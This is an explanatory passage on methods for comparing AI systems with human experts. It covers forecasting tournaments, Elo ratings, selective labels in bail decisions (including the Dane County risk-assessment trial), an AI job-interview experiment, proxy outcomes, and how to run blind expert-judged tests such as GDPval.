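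The test has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about published statistics such as share prices. The institute acknowledges that AI may have an advantage on these because it can look up large amounts of data. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and are more often about one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no system had done before.

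The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and today's AI systems answer different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The human score also rests on a small sample of 521 dataset questions and 57 market questions, and the two types of question count equally toward the overall result.

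Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises further objections. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its points are strong. The superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts. Earlier research found that teams do better. Good Judgment also cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. An AI that copies the market price can be as accurate as the crowd, but it adds nothing for a user who could look up the price.

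Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI forecast US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. But the US central bank normally makes only eight of these decisions a year, so the test can't cover many more than a dozen.

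Its other evidence for a human lead is not much stronger. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls the superforecasters' earlier lead on market questions "commanding", at 80.3 against 75.8 for the nearest AI. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the index used for these scores runs from 0% to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess. The scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, a gap of about 0.02. With 57 questions and a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval would extend 0.039 on either side, about twice that gap. The superforecasters may well have been better, but neither their earlier lead nor Cassi's later one is large enough to rule out luck.

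New AI systems also enter every two weeks. One respondent in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that, with enough attempts, one system will eventually pass the human score by chance. This is the same problem as picking the best of several systems.

### Ratings from pairwise matches

Many contests produce wins and losses instead of probabilities. The *Elo* system, which comes from chess, turns these into a rating for each player. If A's rating is d points higher than B's, A's expected win rate, with a draw counted as half a win, is

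E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score, E, of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, and a lead of 200 points gives about 76%. After each match, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. With K = 20, a favourite with a 100-point lead gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a defeat.

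The *Bradley-Terry* model uses the same idea but fits all the matches at once. If players A and B have strengths a and b, A beats B with probability a/(a + b). Setting each player's strength to 10^(rating/400) gives the Elo formula. Bradley-Terry is usually better for comparing AI systems, because a fixed version of a system doesn't improve between matches, so the order of the matches shouldn't affect its rating.

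Ratings need intervals too. If A wins 64 of 100 independent matches, its true lead could be anywhere from about 30 to 175 points.

Single ratings can also mislead when the players can't be put in one order. Suppose A beats B in 70% of matches, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 70%. If every pair plays equally often, all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts 50% for every match. An organisation that uses C today would conclude from the ratings that switching makes no difference, even though B usually beats C and A usually loses to it. Evaluators should therefore publish the results for each pair alongside the ratings.

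Counting wins also ignores how large each win was. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of questions. If each question were a match, this would be a 100-point Elo lead. But the two teams' average scores were almost equal, because many of the bots' wins were larger than the Pros'.

### Diplomacy and dogfights

Games were a common way of comparing AI with people long before these tournaments. In 2022 Cicero, an AI system from Meta, played in an anonymous online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate privately and then move at the same time. Anonymity mattered because players who know that one of them is a machine may refuse to ally with it or may gang up on it. A good result in such a league is evidence that an AI can negotiate with people who have no special reason to distrust it. It is weaker evidence about negotiations in which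 people know who they are dealing with and remember who broke past agreements.

In 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its AlphaDogfight trials, in which the winning AI beat a human fighter pilot in simulated combat. The rules favoured the AI, and so did perfect information, meaning that the software was given its opponent's exact position, which a real pilot has to work out from sight and instruments. The win shows that the AI could fly and shoot well in the simulator, but not whether it could find an enemy, recognise a friendly aircraft or decide that a fight wasn't worth the risk.

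### When people disagree about the aim

Both games have a winner because the rules define winning. A forecasting tournament also has a goal set in advance, but that goal may not match the decision someone has to make.

Suppose a town evacuates whenever the forecast chance of a flood is above 10%. If the true chance is 12%, a forecast of 8% adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, but the town fails to evacuate. If the true chance is 50%, a forecast of 80% adds 0.09, but the town evacuates either way. The town may therefore be better off with a forecaster who ranks lower overall but is more accurate around 10%, particularly since errors about rare disasters can have little effect on an average score. The tournament also doesn't test whether 10% is the right threshold, which depends on how many unnecessary evacuations the residents would accept to prevent a death.

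Decision-makers also need to know what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how a cut in police funding would affect crime. It reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasting questions. Newer systems may have improved, but a high place in an ordinary tournament doesn't show that they have.

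A more accurate forecast can settle a disagreement about facts, such as which of two patients the last intensive-care bed would help more, but people still have to decide whether age or order of arrival should also count.

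## Scoring decisions whose alternatives were never tried

Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem of selective labels, but comparisons of many other decisions do not. The standard example is pretrial release, where a court judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. The court finds out whether a released person returns for trial and whether the police arrest them again, but nobody observes whether a jailed person would have offended if released. The records would look the same whether the judge had prevented a robbery or jailed someone harmless.

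*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes selective labels as pervasive well beyond criminal justice. These labels make it difficult to compare an algorithm with a human expert in exactly the cases where the two disagree.

### Why the records can't rank the two

Suppose a court judge sees 100 people and releases 70. Of these, 14 fail, meaning that they miss a court date or the police arrest them again. An algorithm would also release 70 of the 100. The judge releases 55 of the algorithm's 70, and 6 of those 55 fail. The other 15 stay in jail.

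| Who would release them | People | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | 6 |
| Only the court judge | 15 | 8 |
| Only the algorithm | 15 | Unknown, 0 to 15 |
| Neither | 15 | Unknown, but irrelevant to the comparison |

The algorithm's failures therefore number between 6 and 21. The court judge's 14 is inside that range, so we can't tell from the data which did better. The algorithm does better only if fewer than 8 of the 15 jailed people would have failed.

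Scoring the algorithm only on people whose outcomes are known can make it look better than it is. Scored this way, it would have 6 failures among 55 people (11%), compared with the court judge's 14 among 70 (20%). But those 55 are the people both decision-makers considered safe. The comparison leaves out everyone the court judge detained but the algorithm would have released, and those people may be much riskier.

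More data of the same kind would not help. With 100,000 people in the same proportions, the algorithm would have between 6,000 and 21,000 failures, and the court judge's 14,000 would still fall within that range. The same problem arises whenever the algorithm and the judge release equally many people, because everyone the judge jailed but the algorithm would have released might have failed. The records alone can therefore never prove that the algorithm would have had fewer failures.

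### Filling the gap with assumptions

The easiest remedy is to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with similar records. If released people who resemble the 15 fail 20% of the time, the evaluator adds 3 failures to the algorithm's 6 and concludes that the algorithm does better, with 9 failures to 14.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for an exact answer of this kind. First, among people with the same record, release must be unrelated to how they would behave if released. Second, some people with each type of record must have been released. If the judge jails everyone accused of armed robbery, there are no released defendants to compare them with.

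The condition about behaviour is usually doubtful. A court judge hears the lawyers and may notice that a defendant's employer has come to vouch for him. The emergency doctors in *Auditing for Human Expertise* also knew things about their patients that the risk score left out. If the court judge had good unrecorded reasons for jailing the 15, those defendants are riskier than their records suggest, and this method makes the algorithm look better than it is. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information leads to misleading evaluations. It adds that the same can happen when borrowers turn down a loan, because they may know something about their finances that the bank doesn't.

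Another approach uses agreement among experts to fill in missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that fills in a bad outcome whenever several decision-makers consistently reject a case. This assumes that experts are right when they agree, which is part of what the comparison should test. If the experts all rejected a case by mistake, an algorithm that correctly accepted it would be scored as wrong.

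Evaluators who trust none of these assumptions can report *bounds*, the lowest and highest values the data allow, which in the example are 6 and 21 failures. It also helps to state what would change the ranking. The algorithm does worse than the court judge only if more than 8 of the 15 people whom only it would release would have failed. That is a rate above 53%, nearly five times the rate among the 55 people both would release. Disputed cases can be that different from agreed ones, since the 15 people whom only the court judge released did fail at a rate of 53%.

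### Lenient and strict court judges

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less by chance, for example according to who is on duty. Some judges release far more people than others, so evaluators can see what happened to people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used such differences to compare an algorithm with judges.

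Suppose a lenient colleague of the court judge above sees 100 similar people and releases 85, of whom 20 fail. The evaluator asks the algorithm to pick the 15 riskiest of the 85. If 9 of those 15 failed, jailing all 15 would have left 70 people free, of whom 11 failed. The stricter judge also released 70 people, of whom 14 failed. Every outcome in this comparison is known because the lenient colleague released all 85.

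The method requires cases to be assigned to judges at random. If the lenient judge works on weekdays and the strict one on Saturday nights, they probably see different kinds of arrest. The comparison must also hold the number of releases fixed, since any court can reduce failures by jailing more people.

Even then, the 11 failures reflect the lenient colleague's decisions combined with the algorithm's. The colleague jailed 15 people, and the algorithm chose 15 more to jail. On its own, the algorithm might have released some of the people the colleague jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The method therefore provides good evidence about using an algorithm to add detentions to a lenient court judge's decisions, but weaker evidence about replacing judges altogether.

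Kleinberg and colleagues point out the further difficulty that court judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts. Suppose a judge jails a man who has threatened his wife and releases two people who tend to forget appointments. This choice may increase the number of failures and still be the one most people would want.

### Randomising the advice

Random assignment avoids many of these assumptions. A bank can lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses in exchange for the data. A court can hardly release defendants at random, and the law may require a human to make the decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2025) therefore randomises whether the decision-maker sees the algorithm's advice and leaves every decision to a person. Its method compares a human alone,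 a human with AI advice, and the AI alone.

They apply it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the court judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which does. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple scoring tool, uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns these scores and local considerations into a recommendation. The court judge saw the recommendation in a random half of cases.

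Randomisation makes the two groups of cases alike on average, including in ways that aren't recorded. If the court judge had decided when to consult the PSA, she might have done so mainly in difficult cases, and the advice would then have seemed to cause mistakes. Because she was shown the PSA in a random set of cases, the researchers can estimate its effect without knowing why she decided as she did.

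The trial was also "single-blind", meaning that arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen the recommendation. The recommendation could therefore affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision. Without blinding, a person who heard that a computer had rated him dangerous might behave differently even under the same bond.

The method also assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues use only first arrests to make this more plausible. A judge who sees the PSA in half of her cases could still learn what it tends to recommend and apply that to the rest, which would hide some of its effect.

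### What the trial can identify

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as right or wrong according to what the person would do on a signature bond. A *false negative* is a signature bond for someone who goes on to commit a new crime. A *false positive* is cash bail for someone who would not have done so. They combine the two errors in a single score:

R = FN + ℓ × FP.

FN and FP are the two errors as shares of all cases, and ℓ is how bad an unnecessary cash bail is relative to a new crime after release. When ℓ = 1, R is the error rate. Someone who thinks an unnecessary cash bail is half as bad as a new crime would set ℓ to 0.5.

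False negatives are visible in both groups. False positives are not, because nobody sees how people with cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But randomisation means that the share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is a correct release that the researchers can count, or cash bail, which is a false positive. If the advice leads to one fewer correct release, it must therefore lead to one more false positive:

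change in R = change in FN − ℓ × change in correct releases.

Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without advice, the court judge gives 700 people signature bonds, and 140 of them commit new crimes while 560 do not. With advice, she gives 680 people signature bonds, and 125 commit new crimes while 555 do not. The advice has prevented 15 false negatives (new crimes by people given signature bonds) and added 5 false positives (unnecessary cash bails). It therefore helps if an unnecessary cash bail is less than three times as bad as a new crime, and does harm if it is worse than that. We can conclude this without knowing the total number of errors in either group.

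The AI alone is harder to assess because no court followed its recommendations automatically. The researchers can still work out what it would have recommended in each case and compare that with the actual decision. An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for the trial's 1,891 cases.

| Who chose a signature bond | Court judge without advice | Court judge with advice |
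|---|---|---|
| Court judge and PSA | 510 | 543 |
| Only the court judge | 195 | 162 |
| Only the PSA | 89 | 70 |
| Neither | 149 | 173 |

The outcomes in the first two rows are known. In the last row, the court judge and the PSA are right or wrong together, so these cases don't affect the difference in their error rates. The uncertainty comes from the third row, which contains 89 of the 943 cases decided without advice, or 9.4%. If all 89 people would have committed new crimes, the PSA would have made 89 mistakes that the judge avoided. If none of them would have, the judge made 89 mistakes that the PSA would have avoided. With ℓ = 1, the difference could therefore lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide.

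Data from the other group narrow this range. When given advice, the court judge gave signature bonds to more of the people for whom the PSA recommended one, so more of their outcomes are known. Only about 7% of cases remain unresolved, and the range shrinks to about 15 points or less. Such bounds can still rank the two decision-makers if one is much harsher than the other, because most of the harsher one's extra false positives are in the second row, where outcomes are known.

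### What happened in Dane County

The court judge agreed with the PSA about 5.6 percentage points more often when she saw its recommendation, but her error rate did not change significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that limiting the recommendation to the most suitable cases, in which people had several high risk scores, would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

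Following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the court judge's decisions did. For new crimes, the judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime after release. Below that ratio, the data don't settle which is better, and the PSA was not clearly preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The paper's summary that replacing the judge leads to worse decisions is therefore somewhat too strong for new crimes. If the two errors are considered equally bad, there is no clear answer for arrested people as a whole, although the PSA's error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for non-white people.

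The earlier version of the paper also gives thresholds for other outcomes, 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crimes. The threshold for violent crimes is probably low because they occurred in only 5% of cases, so nearly everyone on whom a harsher system imposes cash bail would not have committed one anyway.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an openly available language model that is now old, on the same facts as the PSA. It too was harsher than the court judge and would have imposed many more unnecessary cash bails. They prompted it to weigh unnecessary jailing against the risks of release, but didn't specify how much weight to give each. A different prompt or a newer model might do better, and evaluators could check this on the same trial data without involving more defendants.

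These results partly reflect how strict the PSA is. In the cases without advice, it would have imposed cash bail on 36% of people, compared with the court judge's 25%. Even a tool that ranks people accurately by risk will produce more false positives if its cut-off is too strict. Loosening the cut-off might remove many of them, but with more crimes after release. A county that adopts the tool unchanged also adopts its cut-off, so the comparison is still the right one for that county.

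The difference matters when comparing this trial with *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which also studied bail and reached a much less favorable conclusion about court judges. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of court judges did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The paper compares court judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, so it measures skill in choosing whom to release, while the Dane County trial measures total errors when each side applies its own standard. The studies also cover different courts, so both results can be right.

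The Dane County scores leave out some harms. Cash bail counts as correct, and carries no penalty, whenever the person would have committed a crime on a signature bond. But the person may lose a job while in jail, and cash bail may not prevent the crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes an alternative that assigns penalties to the final outcomes and to bail or detention itself. This may be closer to what county officials want to know, but someone has to decide how large the penalty for a month in jail should be.

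Cash bail also isn't the same as jail. Some people pay it and go home, while some people with signature bonds stay in custody because, for example, immigration authorities want to hold them. The results are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases, all from a single county. How court judges use such advice may also change with experience. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method, which would also suit other settings, including trials of AI advice in hospitals.

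### An experiment with job interviews

Employers have more freedom to experiment than courts. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. Applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI told applicants at the start that it was not human. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and the results of a standard test and decided whom to hire, so the experiment randomised who gathered the information but not who made the decisions.

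According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, the main comparison covers 53,660 of the 70,884 applications. Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received offers, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by people, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. PSG's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

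With AI interviews, the number of job offers rose by 12% and the number of employees who stayed a month rose by 17%. Most of the 17% comes from the larger number of offers, because an offer after an AI interview was only about 4% more likely to produce an employee who stayed a month (1.17 / 1.12 ≈ 1.04). Any company can make more offers by lowering its standards, so the extra offers are not a success in themselves. But lower standards would normally mean that a smaller share of hires stay, and here the share rose a little.

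It is less clear why recruiters made more offers. The AI covered the required topics somewhat more reliably, and 42% of its interviews met the researchers' standard for completeness, compared with 39% of the human ones. But recruiters assessed either their own interviews or the AI's, without blinding, and gave the AI's higher scores. The AI's interviews may have given them better information, or they may be harder on candidates they have talked to.

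Randomisation also didn't remove the selective labels. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done, so the experiment can't show which kind of interview led recruiters to turn away more good people. It does show how changing the interviewer affects this company's number of hires and early retention, which is probably what the company most wants to know.

The result may not apply to other kinds of job. Applicants refused to talk to a machine in 5% of AI interviews, and applicants for senior positions might refuse more often. Technical problems occurred in 7% of AI interviews. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study, although according to the paper the company had no part in the analysis. The headline of Chicago Booth's own account, *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, is also broader than the experiment, in which humans still chose whom to hire.

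### When the measured outcome is not the aim

Even complete data can give the wrong answer if they record the wrong thing. A *proxy outcome* is a measurable result that stands in for the one people care about. Courts care about crime, but they can usually count only rearrests. Police sometimes arrest innocent people, and many offenders are never caught. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* uses convictions instead, because a conviction requires much stronger evidence than an arrest. This removes many false accusations but still misses crimes that go undetected or never lead to a conviction.

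An algorithm's release decisions can lead to fewer rearrests than a judge's but more crime. Suppose a court can release only 50 of 100 people. Half of the 100 live in a heavily policed district, where 20% would commit a crime if released and the police would catch half of those who did. The other half live in a district with few patrols, where 40% would commit a crime if released and the police would catch one in ten of those who did.

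| | People who commit crimes | Rearrests |
|---|---|---|
| Court judge releases the 50 from the heavily policed district | 10 | 5 |
| Algorithm releases the 50 from the other district | 20 | 2 |

The algorithm's choice leads to fewer rearrests, 2 compared with 5, but to twice as many people committing crimes. An algorithm that learns from arrest records could easily make this choice, because the second district looks safer in those records. Using convictions instead would not solve the problem, since the police still have to catch people before a court can convict them.

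Staying in a job is a similarly weak measure of merit. PSG judges the quality of its hires by whether they start work and stay for at least a month. But some people stay because they have no other offer, and some of the best workers leave because they get one. Suppose that of 100 people hired after AI interviews, 90 stay and 50 serve customers well, while of 100 hired after human interviews, 80 stay and 65 serve customers well. The AI interviews would score higher on retention even though they led to 15 fewer hires who serve customers well. In a later version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of hired workers, which makes it less likely that this happened at PSG.

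An overall average can be a misleading measure of fairness. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a public employment service with about 497,000 records of candidates matched to vacancies. Treatment looked equal overall but differed by salary and age, and between people who belonged to more than one group.

Evaluators can reduce the danger by adding an outcome with different weaknesses. Missed court dates, for instance, don't depend on how many police patrol a district, although some people miss them because they had no transport. If an algorithm does better on both rearrests and missed dates, uneven policing is less likely to explain its lead. If measuring the aim itself is expensive, measuring it in a random sample may be enough. A company like PSG could have supervisors rate recorded customer calls from 200 new employees six months after hiring, without telling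 the supervisors who had interviewed each employee.

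## Running a blind head-to-head test with expert judges

When outcomes are missing or would take too long to arrive, evaluators can run a blind head-to-head test with experts as judges. The procedure has nine steps. Evaluators choose the cases, collect answers from the AI and the human experts, remove signs of where each answer came from and randomise the order in which judges see them. They word the question, decide how to count ties, assign several judges to each case and ask the judges to guess the source of each answer. They must also publish the plan before any judge sees an answer.

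Two published tests show how this works. In *GDPval*, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, professionals compared documents, spreadsheets and slides made by AI with the work of people in their own occupation (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues). In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), two doctors scored lists of possible diagnoses for emergency patients, some written by AI models and the rest by two other doctors. The judges scored each list separately instead of choosing between two, but the study otherwise followed many of the same steps.

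### Choosing cases and collecting answers

The cases should be a random sample of the work the AI would do. People who pick cases by hand tend to include fewer complicated ones than the ordinary workload contains. Evaluators can detect this by comparing the sample with the workload on simple features, such as patients' ages or the number of documents per task.

Brodeur and colleagues drew 80 cases at random from two weeks at a Boston hospital and could use 79 of them. They drew only from patients admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care, so the results don't cover people the emergency department sent home. A missed diagnosis could be especially dangerous for those people because nobody is monitoring them.

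Another risk with published cases is that the AI may have seen the answers in training. In a separate experiment, Brodeur and colleagues split 143 published cases into those from before and after the end of the model's training data. The model included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, which is not a significant difference. But the percentages imply that there were only 34 later cases, so a true drop of 20 points would also fit the data.

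Both sides should then answer every case from the same information, and a missing answer should count as a failure. Suppose an AI gives no answer in 10 of 100 cases and wins 50 of the other 90. Its win rate is 50% if evaluators count the missing answers as losses and 56% if they drop them. A total smaller than the number of cases suggests that evaluators dropped missing answers. Brodeur and colleagues scored three missing lists, two from a doctor and one from an AI model, as zero.

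### Hiding the source

Deleting the AI's name doesn't hide its style, so evaluators should put both sides' answers into a common format. For the invented pneumonia case, that could be a form with one box each for the drug, the dose and the review date.

Brodeur and colleagues used a program to extract the diagnoses from each answer and a language model to spell out abbreviations such as "PE" for pulmonary embolism. The judges saw only a ranked list of up to five diagnoses. An emergency doctor compared 100 rewritten lists with the originals to check that the meaning hadn't changed. It had changed in one, where the software had turned the diagnoses into a list of follow-up tests, and the researchers corrected that list by hand.

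GDPval's answers are harder to disguise, because the layout of a slide deck is part of its quality. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from filenames but left style and content alone, which kept the comparison realistic but weakened the blinding. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The researchers acknowledge that judges may have recognised the source.

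The order of the answers can also affect judges' choices. If judges choose the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, an AI whose answers always come first will win 60% of comparisons against an equally good human expert. With random order, it will win about 50%. Evaluators can measure the effect by comparing the AI's win rate when its answer came first with its win rate when it came second.

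Showing judges one pair at a time helps keep the test blind. GDPval's judges ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables at a time. A judge who sees three documents in a similar style and a fourth in a different one may work out that a person wrote the fourth.

### Wording the question

Asking judges "Which plan would you follow for this patient tonight?" is closer to the actual decision than asking "Which plan is better?" The second question leaves judges to apply their own standards, and one may reward thoroughness while another rewards caution. Evaluators should also ask whether each plan would be acceptable on its own, because an AI can win 60% of comparisons in which no doctor would use either plan.

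Judges' written reasons show whether they answered the intended question. GDPval's judges had to justify each verdict, and Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the justifications by type. Claude, Google's Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions, whereas GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. If most of the reasons concerned layout, the verdicts would be a poor comparison of content.

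### Counting ties

Judges should be able to declare a tie, since forcing them to choose between equal answers adds noise. In GDPval, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, judges could rate one piece of work "better than", "as good as" or "worse than" the other. Evaluators then have to decide how to count ties.

Suppose the AI wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40%.

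| How ties count | Headline result |
|---|---|
| As losses | 40% |
| As half a win | 50% |
| As wins | 60% |

The two sides are evenly matched, and the second method gives the 50% that most readers would expect. If ties count as wins, parity here is 60%, so an AI that scored 55% would be behind. Leaving ties out also gives 50% in this example, but it can exaggerate a small lead. With 12 wins, 80 ties and 8 losses, the AI wins 60% of the comparisons that had a winner, although judges saw no difference in most cases.

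Published results are hard to compare unless they give wins, ties and losses separately. Epoch AI, for example, shows GDPval results as wins alone by default, with wins plus ties as an option. Evaluators should also check how often each judge declares a tie. A judge who declares ties in 70% of cases when colleagues do so in 20% may be tired or may have misunderstood the instructions.

### How many judges and how many cases

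With only one judge per case, evaluators can't tell whether a verdict reflects the answers or that judge's taste. With several, they can measure rater agreement. GDPval's judges agreed with one another 71% of the time on a scale that allows for partial agreement. A win for the AI counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the agreement between two verdicts is

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

If one judge declares a win and another a tie, that counts as half an agreement. Judges who picked verdicts at random, with 40% wins, 20% ties and 40% losses, would score 52% agreement. On that assumption, the 71% agreement is only about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

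Experts also disagreed in *GDPval*'s second check. Patwardhan and colleagues gave other experts comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and 23% of the new ratings preferred GPT-5's work. One verdict is therefore weak evidence about a single task, although the average over many tasks can still be informative.

The precision of that average depends mainly on the number of cases. For n independent comparisons without ties, the 95% margin around a win rate p is

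1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A win rate of 50% on 220 tasks, the size of GDPval's public set, has a margin of error of 6.6 points either way, so the true rate could be 44% or 56%. An evaluator needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

In GDPval, each AI model did every task three times and three judges assessed each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. If all of these were independent, the margin of error would shrink to 2.2 points. But comparisons on the same task tend to go the same way. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 1,980 comparisons give about as much information as 580 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 4 points.

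Expert time is expensive, and each GDPval comparison took more than an hour on average. For a fixed budget, extra cases usually help more than extra judges per case. Under the same assumption, 600 verdicts give a margin of error of 4.0 points if they cover 600 cases once each, and 5.1 points if they cover 200 cases three times each. A sensible compromise is to use one judge for most cases and several for a random subset, to measure agreement between judges.

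### Checking whether the blinding held

After giving a verdict, each judge should guess which answer came from the AI, with "can't tell" as an option. Asking earlier would encourage judges to look for clues while they compare the answers. With 200 independent guesses about pairs of one human and one AI answer, a success rate above about 57% is unlikely to be luck.

Evaluators should then break down the AI's win rate by guess. Suppose judges make 600 comparisons and declare no ties.

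| Judge's guess about the source | Comparisons | AI wins | AI's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| Wrong | 120 | 54 | 45% |
| Can't tell | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| All | 600 | 339 | 56.5% |

When judges guessed which answer was the AI's, they were right 71% of the time, so the blinding failed. The AI's overall lead comes entirely from comparisons in which judges recognised its answer. When they mistook the human's answer for the AI's, they preferred the human's answer 55% of the time. Judges therefore tended to prefer whichever answer they believed was the AI's.

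This pattern may have causes other than bias in favour of AI. Judges who expect AI to do well may choose the answer they prefer and then assume that the AI wrote it, in which case their guess did not affect their verdict. The features that reveal the AI's answer may also be useful. For example, a page of warning signs in a pneumonia plan can suggest that an AI wrote it, but a doctor might reasonably want that page.

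A small experiment can help separate these explanations. Evaluators tell judges which decision came from the AI in a random half of comparisons and say nothing in the rest. If the labels raise the AI's win rate from 56% to 65%, the judges favour AI, and recognition has probably inflated the blinded result too. If the labels make no difference, recognition probably matters little for these judges.

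A test with failed blinding still measures what judges prefer, but their preferences include their attitudes to AI. Evaluators should say so and report separately the results for comparisons where judges answered "can't tell". In the example, these results don't support an AI lead, but they don't prove equality either, because answers that judges can't tell apart may be unusually similar, which pushes the win rate towards 50%. If the decision depends on the size of the lead, it is better to put the answers into a common format and repeat the test with new judges.

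### Publishing the plan first

Evaluators who have already seen the verdicts can count ties in whichever way suits them, exclude an inconvenient judge or emphasise a subgroup with favourable results. GDPval, for example, covers 44 occupations. If AI and professionals were equally good in all of them, testing each one separately at the usual 5% level would still produce about two significant differences by chance.

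Stopping early causes a similar problem. An evaluator who checks the results five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant difference has about a 14% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, instead of 5%.

A published plan should fix the number of cases, the question, the main result, the treatment of ties and the reasons for excluding a verdict. Readers can then look for discrepancies, such as 300 planned cases but only 240 reported. If there is no plan, readers can still try other ways of counting, provided the report gives the full counts of wins, ties and losses.

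### GDPval's results

Patwardhan and colleagues chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. From these, they picked 44 mostly computer-based occupations with high total wages, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 per occupation. The tasks take about seven hours on average. In one, a concierge at a private golf club has to turn notes and screenshots into a guide to handling reservations.

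The results from human judges come from the 220 public tasks, five for each occupation. Five tasks are far too few to compare occupations with any confidence. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. The professionals won the other 52.4%, so they were ahead even if every tie counts for the model.

AI systems have since overtaken the human experts on this measure. In a later conference poster on *GDPval* by Patwardhan and colleagues, the best model won or tied roughly 74% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human work won the other 15.1% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more of the comparisons were ties.

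OpenAI's table does not give the share of ties or say who the judges were. The judges' identity matters because OpenAI also has an automated grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5. In the original paper, this grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader agreed with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models often favour their own answers. Without knowing who judged GPT-5.5, it is hard to be sure how much of the rise since launch human professionals would confirm.

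Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but ranks AI systems against each other, using Elo ratings from blind comparisons. It fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, which implies that it would beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 82% of the time. The benchmark's description doesn't specify who or what the judges are. Its scale has no human reference point, so the ratings can't show whether a system does better than professionals.

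### File formats and missing context

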